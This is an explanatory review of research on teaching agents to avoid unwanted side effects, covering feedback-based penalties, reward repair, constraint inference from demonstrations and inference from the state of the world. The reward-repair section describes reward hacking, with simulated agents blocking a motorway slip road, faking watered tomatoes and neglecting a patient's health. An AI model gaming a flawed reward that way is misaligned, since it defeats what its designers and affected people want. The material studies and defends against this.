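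When the researchers tried the formats one at a time, corrections again needed the fewest answers but required constant supervision. Approvals needed many more answers, and rankings were less effective, but both worked better when combined with corrections. The best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task and after them in the vase task. A designer would rarely know the best order in advance, which is the main argument for letting the agent choose.

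These results assume that every answer is immediate and accurate. A program generated the feedback in three of the tasks. For Freeway, the researchers used existing recordings of human players' gameplay and eye movements. They leave studies with users to future work.

The people in these tasks would also have had very little to teach. The city had only three kinds of ground to tell apart: concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle. An owner could settle the whole penalty with three well-chosen answers, because the designers had already restricted the classifier to the surface and the presence of puddles. In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the description that the box-pushing agent learned from. The agent could then receive conflicting answers about situations that looked identical to it, and it became worse at avoiding damage. An owner can teach the agent about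 rugs only if a designer includes the floor type in that description. The owner needs to say very little partly because the designers have already worked out what an owner might care about.

### Repairing a written reward

Some harm is hard to judge from a single action. A day of lockdown during an epidemic may be sensible or excessive, depending on what came before and what follows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that learns from comparisons of whole runs of behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high written reward through behaviour the designer did not want, often because the reward leaves something out.

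Preference-Based Reward Repair keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction to it. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares runs of this agent with runs of a reference policy, which does the task some other way, such as by imitating human drivers. A neural network then learns a correction for each step of a run, based on the state, the action and the next state. The agent trains on the corrected reward in the next round.

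In the door example, the written reward gives 8 points for leaving the door open and 7 for closing it. Suppose the reference policy closes the door, and the householder prefers its run to the agent's. The network could account for this by giving extra points to the reference run or by taking points off the agent's run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed its training loss, the quantity that the network learns to minimize, to favour taking points off. The loss has three parts:

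- The first is large when the corrected reward disagrees with the person's preferences. It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the method for fitting λ, so a bigger gap in points makes the preference more certain.
- The second discourages any correction to a pair of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly.
- The third applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and discourages any correction to the run that the person preferred.

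The network might therefore take 3 points off the open-door run, reducing it to 5, and leave the closed-door run at 7. Under the corrected reward, the predicted probability that the householder will prefer the closed door is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88 per cent. The correction works as a penalty for leaving the door open, although nobody has told the agent about the vase or the wind.

The researchers chose this design because reward hacking usually arises where a written reward is too high. When they removed the last two parts of the loss, the network learned to give extra points for whatever the reference policy did. In a task about watering tomatoes, the agent then went to the few tomatoes that the reference policy had watered and did not explore the rest of the board. The two parts have less influence as comparisons accumulate, so the network can still learn to add points where the written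 reward is too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks from earlier work on reward hacking. They made the tomato task from "AI Safety Gridworlds" harder by changing the board's layout.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps restrictions high when infections are low | 6,241 |
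| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Controlling cars that join a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that traffic on the motorway stays fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

The lockdown and motorway tasks come closest to side-effect problems, because the agent causes harm that the written reward ignores. In the tomato task, the reward is a faulty measure of the job itself, so success there is evidence that the method can repair a reward, but not specifically that it can learn a penalty for side effects.

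### How much data a repair needs

The researchers compared repair with learning a whole reward from people's preferences. They also tested another method that learns a correction, which picks the comparisons whose outcomes it is least able to predict, and versions of both methods that keep the agent close to the reference policy. The final alternative kept the agent close to that policy without collecting any comparisons.

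After two rounds, repair led to clearly better behaviour than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the motorway task, learning from scratch did equally well. With more repetitions, repair beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of every task except the motorway. No alternative significantly beat repair once the comparisons had begun.

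The tomato task shows how a written reward can reduce the number of comparisons needed. After 1,800 comparisons, the agent that learned from scratch had seen many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes. It learned to treat being next to a tomato as good in itself, and stayed beside a single one. The written reward already gave points for watering each tomato, so the network only had to learn that the sprinkler should not earn points.

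This advantage depends on the written reward being roughly right. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, repair no longer brought the agent close to the best behaviour in the tomato task, and they suggest that learning from scratch would probably be better in such cases. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less. Even a random one left the results largely unchanged, perhaps because it differed enough from what the agent was doing.

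Repair still takes many comparisons. The method compares every sampled run of the agent with every sampled run of the reference policy, so 79 runs of each produce 6,241 comparisons in a round of the lockdown task. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need more than 17 hours for that round, and about an hour for the 361 comparisons in a round of the motorway task. Only a few steps may need correcting, but a method that learns only which of two long runs is better has to work out which ones.

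A program answered all of these questions in place of people. It labelled each pair of runs using the true reward, with random errors that were more common when the two runs were nearly equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that collecting so many judgements from experts would have been too expensive. In the tomato task, they found that slightly noisier labels made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise setting. Doubling it means that a pair the program would have labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time is labelled correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

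Longer training exposed a further weakness. When the researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards for more steps than they had used during the repair, behaviour stayed as good or improved in the motorway and lockdown tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They advise training a new agent for about as long as the agents in the repair. The deterioration suggests that the correction removed the faults an agent finds in a training run of that length, but left others that an agent can find with more training.

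The choice of comparisons can also stop a repair too early. Under strong assumptions, including error-free answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, though not necessarily the best available. Suppose the corrected agent closes the door but crushes a cup on its way, and the reference policy does something worse. The householder prefers the agent's run, and if the written reward also ranked that run higher, the loss discourages further correction. The agent may then keep crushing cups even though another route would avoid them.

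### Studies with real raters

Recent studies with feedback from real people are much smaller, and they learned whole reward functions instead of side-effect penalties. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes in each session. Comparing groups of behaviours led to better results than comparing pairs in seven of the ten sessions, although participants found pairs easier to use. The researchers claimed no statistical significance for such a small sample.

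*CRED* (2026) tests a way of choosing which pairs of robot movements to show a person. Its 25 participants answered six questions for each task. For one task, the researchers told participants that routes over grass might use more energy. They compared the reward inferred from the answers with a "ground truth" reward, and suggested that a few poor results came from people who had not followed the instructions. The study therefore seems to measure how well people can convey a goal that somebody else has given them. A householder who wants to protect a vase has no such instructions, and researchers have no correct reward to check the householder's answers against.

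People also use rating scales unevenly, which matters for any method that asks how severe the damage is. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated short stretches of behaviour, and some put only one example in certain classes. The method still worked with their ratings, but the researchers warn that systems tested only on simulated feedback may fail when real people give inconsistent or biased feedback. If an owner called nearly all damage severe, an agent like Anand and Saisubramanian's would have hardly any examples of mild damage to learn from, and asking about severity would tell it little more than a rejection alone.

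## Learning what to avoid from demonstrations

People who answer a robot's queries know they are teaching it. But people also reveal what they mind in everyday activities, because they accept delays to avoid certain things. An agent that sees someone take a detour can treat it as evidence that they wanted to avoid something on the shorter route, even if they never said so.

### What a detour reveals

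Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and a person walks 10 steps round a lawn instead of 6 steps across it. If they chose the best route for themselves, and care only about the number of steps and the lawn, then crossing the lawn carries a penalty of at least 4 points for them, on top of the penalty for the steps.

The walk sets no upper limit on the penalty for crossing the lawn. Someone who puts it at 5 points takes the same route as someone who puts it at 500, or who would never cross. The agent would have to see the person cross to find an upper limit. If they cross when the way round takes 30 steps, the penalty is at most 24 points.

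The person may also have no objection to crossing the lawn. If the path runs past a flower bed that gives them 5 points' worth of pleasure, going round loses them only 5 points overall, while crossing the lawn loses them 6, so they go round. An agent that infers they object to crossing the lawn will then make pointless detours round other lawns.

Three methods published between 2018 and 2023 deal with this ambiguity by making different assumptions. Successors from 2025 and 2026 keep many of these assumptions.

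### Assuming that the task reward is known

The flower bed stops being a problem if the agent already knows everything the person gains and loses on the way. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used this assumption to infer constraints, meaning things that a person must not or cannot do. Their method generates routes with a better balance of gains and losses than the one the demonstrator took. They assume that each of these routes breaks some constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The robotics method *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies the same rule.

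When someone walks round the lawn even though crossing it would give a higher reward, the choice shows that something on the lawn is off limits, but not what. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a way to rank the possible prohibitions. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) They assume that people choose noisily, with the probability of a route proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. If the only routes are walking round (total reward −10) and crossing (−6), and nothing forbids crossing, the probability of walking round is e^−10/(e^−10 + e^−6), or about 2 per cent. A prohibition on crossing raises that to 100 per cent, so it explains the walk far better.

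The algorithm builds up a list of prohibitions as follows.

1. It predicts how people would behave if they followed the known reward and no further rules.
2. For each candidate, which can be a single place, action or feature of the environment, it calculates the share of predicted routes that would include it.
3. It discards every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
4. It forbids the remaining candidate with the largest share, because people should often have done this and never did.
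5. It repeats the process with the new prohibition in force, and stops when another one would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on how far this step-by-step search can fall short of the best possible set of prohibitions. After two rounds, the prohibitions rule out at least 75 per cent as much of the predicted behaviour as the best possible pair would, and the figure stays above 63 per cent for any number of rounds. The bound covers how well the prohibitions explain the demonstrations, but it does not guarantee that the demonstrators were obeying them.

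In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 board, the algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway.

Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. They learned the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle, so here the "known" reward also came from human behaviour. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but also forbade three squares that were not part of it.

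Such errors are hard to avoid. If the algorithm could forbid any combination of places and actions, the best explanation of the data would always be that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one prohibition at a time and stopping early. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) narrows the prohibitions by using demonstrations of several tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The person making the sandwich may never open the dishwasher, but the person clearing the table probably will, so the robot learns that opening it is allowed.

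The algorithm also needs demonstrations that contain no violations. If one person in a hundred cuts across the lawn, the algorithm rules out crossing the lawn as a possible constraint, even if the other 99 took care to walk around it.

In a later paper, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still treat the reward as known in their main method, but the agent no longer needs a description of how the world responds to its actions. It learns a model of this from the demonstrations, then looks for two kinds of evidence about what to avoid. First, it looks for points on a route where the demonstrator could have gained by turning slightly but did not. For example, a walker who keeps exactly to the edge of the lawn reveals where the edge is. Second, it imagines routes close to the demonstrated ones that would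 have earned more reward. It treats these as violations, so nobody has to walk on the lawn to provide an example. Zhang and colleagues report safer behaviour in simulated robot tasks than with earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

### Staying within what safe demonstrators did

In most settings, nobody can write down the demonstrator's reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method, CoCoRL, that doesn't try to infer it. CoCoRL assumes only that every demonstrator behaved safely and that designers have listed the features on which safety depends.

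CoCoRL describes each demonstrator's behaviour by how much of each feature it involves on average. Suppose one resident takes 10 steps on the path and none on the grass, and another cuts a corner, taking 6 steps on the path and 2 on the grass. An agent that copies each of them half the time averages 8 steps on the path and 1 on the grass. CoCoRL allows any behaviour whose averages match some mixture of the demonstrators', a region called the convex hull. It turns the region's boundaries into limits, and a standard algorithm then finds the behaviour within those limits that earns the most reward on the agent's own task.

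Lindner and colleagues prove that everything in this region is safe. In their setting, each hidden rule limits some weighted total of the features, and if two residents both stay under a limit, so does any mixture of their behavior. The proof doesn't assume that the residents are rational or want the same things. Lindner and colleagues need assumptions of that kind only to prove a further result, that with enough varied and nearly optimal demonstrations, the agent eventually does as well as the true rules allow.

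They also prove that no larger region is guaranteed to be safe. This makes the agent oddly cautious. If every resident takes one or two steps on the grass, an agent that stays off it completely is outside the region. A person would see that avoiding the grass does the lawn no harm, but CoCoRL has no information about which direction is harmful.

In simulated 10-by-10 gridworlds, CoCoRL always produced safe behaviour and approached the best safe result as demonstrations accumulated. Lindner and colleagues compared it with three methods that learn a reward or a penalty from the same demonstrations. All three produced unsafe behaviour, including the one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. In a driving simulator, the agent learned from cars turning left and right at a crossroads and then had to drive straight on. CoCoRL remained safe and did well after about 200 demonstrations. When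 the software could not find a permitted plan, the car stood still before the junction. Cars using the learned penalties usually avoided crashes, but they ignored speed limits and drove too close to other cars. A program supplied all the demonstrations.

The learned penalties did even worse when the researchers changed the task. Lindner and colleagues think this happened because the penalty was the wrong size for the new reward. For the same reason, a designer can't copy a fitted λ from one agent to another.

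They show that some rules cannot be written as a penalty. Suppose the grass survives if people cross it on no more than half of their trips, and the best permitted behaviour is to cross on exactly half. The agent always crosses if the penalty is below 4 points and never crosses if it is above 4. At exactly 4, the two routes score the same, so the agent has no reason to cross on exactly half of its trips.

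Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, take the opposite approach to unknown rewards by learning them together with the prohibitions. Their algorithm sorts demonstrators into groups with different tastes, fits a set of preferences to each group, and searches for prohibitions that make the behaviour of all the groups more probable. This can deal with the flower bed, because if people who don't care about flowers also walk round the lawn, a taste for flowers can't fully explain the detour.

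In a test on a 6-by-6 board with grass, rocks and water, the algorithm received ten simulated routes from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, without labels showing which were which. It correctly inferred that water was off limits to both. But it also marked some ordinary squares as off limits because neither walker had happened to visit them.

### Allowing only the changes seen in examples

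Alex Turner proposed whitelisting in 2018. The agent learns a list of permitted kinds of change, such as a closed door becoming an open one, from examples such as videos of acceptable behaviour. It is penalised for any change that isn't on the list.

The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each belongs to a given class. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that an object is a vase, and after its next action it is 90 per cent sure that the object is shards. Most of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount that moved. There would be no penalty if the list of permitted changes contained "vase to shards". Each entry covers only one direction, so permission to mend a vase doesn't include permission to break one.

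Unlike the other methods, whitelisting bases the penalty on what happens to the grass rather than on where the agent walks. The agent can cross the lawn without penalty as long as it still looks like a lawn afterwards. If the lawn turns into mud and no example shows that change, the agent is penalized even if nobody has ever walked around it.

Turner tested the idea on 100 random boards of up to 5 by 5 cells. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. With a whitelist and reasonably accurate object recognition, the agent completed every board and broke nothing. With poorer recognition, it failed to complete up to 10 boards. Turner offered no proof of safety. He argued that gaps in the list would make the agent miss opportunities without making it dangerous, but this holds only if the harm changes how the agent classifies an object. Wiping a hard drive with a magnet, for example,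 leaves it looking like a hard drive, so the agent would receive no penalty.

In the discussion of *Worrying about the Vase*, the post that introduced the method, one commenter objected that the agent would interfere with other people's effects on the world, as in the sushi restaurant. A second commenter suggested using an inaction baseline to fix this. Turner replied that the agent would still have a reason to restrict people's reactions to what it does. The second commenter added that the list would have to include the task's important long-term consequences. For example, curing cancer raises life expectancy, and somebody would have to think of permitting that.

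### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

All this evidence consists of what people do, and people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer who sees only a person's actions could work out both what the person wants and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases.

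They prove that any reward function at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The walk round the lawn, for example, fits each of these descriptions equally well:

| What the walker wants | How the walker chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive soon and spare the grass | Takes the best route |
| To arrive late and trample the grass | Always takes the worst route |
| To make exactly the moves they make | Takes whichever next step is most rewarding |
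| Nothing | Walks this way regardless |

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that already contains the walker's behaviour needs only a short addition to specify that the walker wants nothing. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so a walker who wants to trample the grass and always fails is about as simple an explanation as a walker who wants to spare it.

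A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's wants and biases would have to give the size of every such effect. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd descriptions over the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd descriptions are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They argue informally that the true one is longer, and call this a conjecture.

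They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't derive these from behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### Whether the result also covers what to avoid

The proof also applies to an agent that only needs to know what to avoid, because the penalty for crossing a lawn is part of a reward function. Without further assumptions, the walk is compatible with any penalty, including a negative one.

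Scobee and Sastry get around the proof by assuming a planner that chooses well apart from random errors, which rules out a walker who always takes the worst route. They rule out the flower bed by assuming that they know the task reward. Zhang and colleagues do much the same. The inference fails if people make the same mistake every time. For example, if the residents all wrongly believe that the gate on the far side of the lawn is locked, they will walk around the lawn, and each new walk will make the agent more confident that crossing is forbidden, though nobody objects to it. Shah and colleagues make the same assumption about the planner, but they infer people's tastes instead of taking them as given.

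CoCoRL and whitelisting avoid the question of which description is true. All four walkers in the table take the same route, so an agent that only has to walk from the gate to the house can copy them without knowing the answer. Knowing what the walkers want becomes useful when the agent has a different job, such as carrying water across the garden to a fire. A walker who wants to spare the grass would still cross it to reach the fire, but an agent that copies the limits of past behaviour has no basis for making that exception.

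These two methods do need the normative assumption that whatever happens in the demonstrations is acceptable. Whoever selects the demonstrations makes that judgement. If a resident regularly drives over the lawn and nobody removes the recording, CoCoRL counts driving there as safe, and a whitelist may include "grass to mud".

Of the methods described here, only Shah and colleagues' learns values in the full sense, because it estimates how much each group of people likes each kind of ground. Scobee and Sastry's method and its successor infer something narrower, that people avoid something even when they would gain by not avoiding it. They don't learn how strongly people feel about it, or whether they have feelings about it at all. The volunteers walked round a real obstacle, but the algorithm would have drawn the same conclusion if they had walked round a treasured rug. CoCoRL and whitelisting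 infer nothing about what anyone wants. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) likewise train an agent to imitate behaviour that respects constraints.

Copying limits can nevertheless protect more than inferring them. If a vase stands in a corner that no quick route passes, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm doesn't forbid breaking it, because it predicts that demonstrators would stay away from that corner even without a constraint. CoCoRL does forbid it if "broken vases" is one of the features, because no demonstrator broke any, and a whitelist penalizes it if no example shows a vase turning into shards. The designer has to include vases among the features or classes, but nobody has to show that they care about this particular vase.

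## Learning what to leave alone from the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes that a robot should use the state in which it finds the world as evidence of what people want. A robot that has just arrived in a house has no recordings of the residents, but it can look at the house. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of the living room and the residents have been walking past it for months, they have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

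People have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and designers of impact penalties treat this as a reason to discourage all change. Shah and colleagues instead ask which parts of the arrangement took people some effort, so that the robot can protect those and change the rest.

### What a surviving vase reveals

Suppose the robot begins by thinking it equally likely that Alice, the householder, cares about the vase and that she doesn't. If she cares, she never breaks it. If she doesn't, she breaks it on half of her walks past it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that she cares after n walks that leave the vase intact:

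probability that Alice cares = 1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

After one walk the probability is two thirds, and after ten it is about 99.9 per cent. The robot can also rule out an Alice who wants the vase broken, because she would have broken it at the first opportunity.

If Alice never walks past the vase, it survives whether she cares about it or not, so the probability that she cares stays at one half, even if the vase has stood there for twenty years. If a careless Alice would break it on only one walk in a hundred, ten safe walks raise that probability to just 53 per cent. The evidence comes from the chances she had to break the vase, so its age matters only if she had more of them as time went on.

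The robot also has to know what would have happened without any effort from Alice. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a dusty vase. Dust settles regardless of what Alice wants, so a robot that knows this won't conclude that she likes her vases dusty. A clean floor suggests that she wants it clean, because someone who didn't mind dirt would at some point have walked across it in dirty shoes.

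### Simulating the past

The algorithm that Shah and colleagues built on this idea, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), estimates how much Alice cares as well as whether she does. It describes each state of the house by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of them:

Alice's reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

The algorithm must find the weights, θ. A negative weight on broken vases is the kind of per-feature penalty that the householder's answers required. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, the algorithm assumes that people choose noisily. Alice nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others, but she chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

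For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room once. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while a detour on either side takes 6. Each step loses her 1 point. The robot sees Alice at the far end and an intact vase, but can't tell which side she passed, so it adds up the probabilities of the two detours. The total is about 21 per cent if she doesn't mind breaking the vase, and about 98 per cent if a broken vase would lose her 5 points. The second possibility therefore explains the intact vase much better.

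In a real house there are far more possible pasts, and the algorithm handles them as follows.

1. It starts with a guess at Alice's weights and works out how she would have acted over the last T steps if the guess were right.
2. It considers every past of that length that ends in the observed state, and gives more influence to the more probable ones.
3. It compares the features in these pasts with the features that Alice would have produced on average under the guess. If intact vases are more common in the pasts than the guess predicts, it raises their weight.
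4. It repeats the process with the new weights until they stop changing.

The algorithm uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the probability of the observed state. It builds up the sums over possible pasts from one time step to the next, so it doesn't have to list each past separately.

The intact vase, like the walk round the lawn, sets no upper limit on how much Alice cares. Shah and colleagues limit the estimate with a prior, a starting assumption that weights near zero are more likely. The size of the learned penalty therefore depends partly on how strong a prior the designer chose.

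### Learned and value-agnostic penalties compared

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on a set of gridworlds. In each one, Alice acts for some time before the robot arrives. They gave the robot a task reward that usually leaves out something Alice cares about, and scored its behaviour with a separate true reward.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares four agents. The first followed only the task reward. The second also received a penalty for any departure from the features of the starting state. The third instead received a penalty based on relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. The fourth added the reward inferred by RLSP to the task reward.

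| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty for any departure | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty weight | Only with a small penalty weight | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
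| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first test, the robot has to reach a purple door and the shortest route goes through a vase. Alice evidently walked round it, so RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases. Relative reachability protects the vase because breaking it is irreversible. RLSP also infers that Alice slightly likes carpets, because her way round the vase usually crosses one.

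The second test adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent with the simplest penalty breaks the train at once, because the penalty applies to changes in the train's position and a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability avoids this because breaking the train is irreversible too. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants and so its position doesn't help to explain the state of the room.

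In the apple test, the robot finds a basket containing two apples near some trees. The task reward is zero, so the robot has to infer from the basket that Alice wants more apples picked, and RLSP does. Neither penalty could have succeeded, because without a task reward, an agent penalized for changing things does best by doing nothing. The test shows that RLSP can infer what Alice wants done, but it doesn't test whether RLSP avoids side effects.

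The battery test is closer to one. The train now stops after ten steps without a fresh battery, and Alice has already used one of her two batteries to keep it running. The task reward includes keeping the train running in the easy version, but covers only reaching the door in the hard version. Both penalties count using the second battery as damage, so those agents use it only if the task reward includes a running train and the penalty weight is small. The penalties also give them no reason to keep the train running, since it would have stopped if they had done nothing. RLSP infers from the missing battery that Alice thinks a running train is worth a battery, so the robot takes the second one to the train. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes having batteries around, because the room would look almost the same if she had wanted to get rid of them.

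In the last test, the vase is on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival is therefore little evidence that she cares about it, and the robot breaks it. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where Alice has been.

On ordinary side effects, RLSP did as well as relative reachability when the vase or train was in Alice's way, and worse when it wasn't. It did better where Alice wanted something changed, which is an important advantage but separate from avoiding ordinary side effects. Shah and colleagues designed these tests to show the properties of their method, including its main weakness, and in all of them Alice had been acting on her own preferences before the robot arrived.

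They also hand-tuned the trade-off between the task reward and the inferred reward or penalty for every method. The table therefore shows what each method can do with a well-chosen weight, but it isn't evidence that a designer who didn't know the true reward would find that weight.

### What the robot assumes about Alice's past

These tests gave the robot Alice's starting position and the initial state of the room. A robot would rarely have this information in practice, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely.

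This mostly weakened the robot's inferences without changing its behaviour. Some of the simulated Alices now started beyond the vase and had no chance to break it, so the intact vase was weaker evidence that Alice cared about it. Others started with an apple already in the basket, so they had picked fewer apples and presumably cared less about them. The robot also stopped wrongly inferring that Alice liked carpets, because many of the additional routes didn't cross one.

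In the test with the far-away vase, the robot failed when it knew where Alice had started but succeeded with a uniform prior over her starting point. If she had started at the purple door, the shortest route to her goal would have taken her past the vase, so finding it intact suggested that she had avoided it. Shah and colleagues explain that considering a wider range of possible pasts keeps the algorithm from fitting too closely to a few. But the real Alice never went near the vase, so the robot protected it because of a detour she didn't make. It might protect a cracked flowerpot for the same reason, even if she would be glad to lose it.

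*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later described the original result of this test as correct, because an algorithm should not learn anything significant from a vase that Alice had no occasion to break. The inference is sound, but the vase still gets broken, and Alice may well have minded that.

The designer also has to choose T, the number of steps for which the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If T is too small, the robot assumes she has taken only one or two actions, which could have served many goals, so it learns little. If T is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid, since the vase seems to have survived more walks than it did, but it gets worse at inferring jobs. If Alice seems to have picked only two apples in 100 steps, the robot infers that she didn't want them much, and if she seems to have waited until the 98th step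 to replace a battery, her behavior is hard to explain with any reward. Shah and colleagues report that in their gridworlds, a wrong T at worst left the robot behaving as if it had only its task reward. They warn that this may not hold in realistic settings, where people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one.

### Combining Alice's reward with the robot's task

The inferred reward is likely to be highest in the observed state, because the algorithm is built on the assumption that Alice was aiming for that state. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The bias is a problem when Alice wants something changed, as she usually does when she gives a robot a job. If she asks it to tidy a messy room, the inferred reward won't favour tidiness, because she left the room messy.

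Shah and colleagues simply add the two rewards, with λ multiplying the task reward:

final reward = Alice's inferred reward + λ × task reward

λ multiplies the penalty in the usual formula, so here a larger λ makes the robot less cautious.

There may be no value of λ that resolves the conflict. Suppose Alice spread her papers over the table while she was working, and the algorithm infers that moving them would lose her 3 points and breaking the vase would lose her 4. The task reward gives the robot 2 points for clearing the table and 3 for taking a shortcut through the vase. The robot clears the table only if λ is above 1.5, but it takes the shortcut if λ is above about 1.33, so any λ that makes it clear the table also makes it break the vase.

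The researchers also tried combining the rewards a second way, by using the task reward as the starting guess for Alice's weights and then running RLSP. The two methods performed very similarly. The second looks more principled, but it assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she gave the robot. The two rewards should differ predictably, because she gave the robot a job to change a state that she had already arranged.

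They suggest separating Alice's inferred reward into two parts, one for the job she was doing and one, which they call the frame, for what she wants left as it is. The robot would keep only the frame and add its own task reward. In the example, the papers belong to Alice's job and the vase to the frame. Once the robot drops the 3 points for the papers, a λ of 1 is enough for it to clear the table and spare the vase.

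To find the frame, an algorithm could look at several people who have different jobs but all dislike broken vases, or at one person whose jobs change over time. Kim and colleagues similarly used demonstrations of several tasks to narrow down their prohibitions. Shah and colleagues did not test the separation. They raise the possibility that the robot should point out the conflict and ask Alice what she wants instead of combining the rewards. The dissertation develops this into a model in which the robot infers an initial belief about her preferences from the room and revises it as they interact.

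### What the designer has to supply

RLSP needs no input from Alice, but the designer must give the robot a model of how the world works and a list of features. Without the model, the robot can't tell what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. In the first test, the features were the number of broken vases, whether someone was standing on a carpet, and the location of each door. The designer has therefore already narrowed down what the owner might care about, as in Anand and Saisubramanian's city.

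Some preferences leave no evidence that the algorithm could use. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there. It is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer the preference. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. The state of the house also depends on what Alice had time to do. Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, which makes it hard to infer how clean he would like it to be.

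A robot that can infer jobs may do an inferred job instead of the one it was given. For example, a robot that Alice has sent to the purple door might stop to pick apples. Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that a robot should learn tasks in this way.

RLSP also assumes that one person shaped the room. Lindner and colleagues note that in any realistic setting many people shape the surroundings, and each must work around the others. If Alice leaves an ugly vase alone because it belongs to her flatmate, RLSP infers that she likes it intact. The robot is then right to protect the vase, but for the wrong reason, and it might go on doing so after the flatmate has moved out and left the vase behind.

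### Simulating backwards in larger worlds

The original algorithm works only where a computer can go through every state, as on a small board. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues adapted it to larger worlds. Their version, Deep RLSP, uses neural networks to sample some of the possible pasts instead of summing over all of them.

One network learns to predict which action Alice took just before the present state, and another predicts what the previous state was. The robot alternates between them to work backwards from the room it sees to a plausible earlier one. It then simulates Alice acting forwards from that earlier room, using its current estimate of her weights. If those weights wrongly imply that she likes broken vases, the vase is intact throughout the backward simulation but broken in the forward one. The robot corrects the weights by the difference between the features in the two simulations,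 and stops when the features match.

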